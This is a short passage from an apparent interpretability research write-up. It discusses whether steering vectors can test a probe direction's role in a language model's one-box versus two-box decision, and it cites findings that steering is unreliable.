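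Steering could test whether the probe's direction affects the choice, but a negative result would be hard to interpret. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering on 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality. The effect varied between questions and was unreliable for many behaviours. It was more reliable where the activations for the two answers were better separated along the steering direction. If a vector failed to turn one-boxers into two-boxers, the direction might be irrelevant to the choice, or the choice might depend on the activations in a way that adding a single vector can't reproduce.
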